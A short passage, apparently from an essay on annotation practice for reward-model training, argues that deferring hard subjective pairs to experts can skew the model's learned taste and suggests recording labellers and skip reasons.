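Agreement is also a poor reason to impose a single answer on questions of taste. Liu and colleagues had annotators follow set guidelines for each pair. They acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences, and that nobody can determine which response is better for some subjective pairs. If experts settle every difficult apology, the reward model will learn ordinary annotators' taste on the easy pairs and experts' taste on the hard ones. Recording who gave each label would at least let the project check for this difference.

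If the project recorded why annotators skipped items, it can avoid much of this expense, because only items skipped for lack of knowledge need an expert. A clearer rule may settle hundreds of ambiguous items at once, and a willing colleague can label a distressing item at the usual rate.
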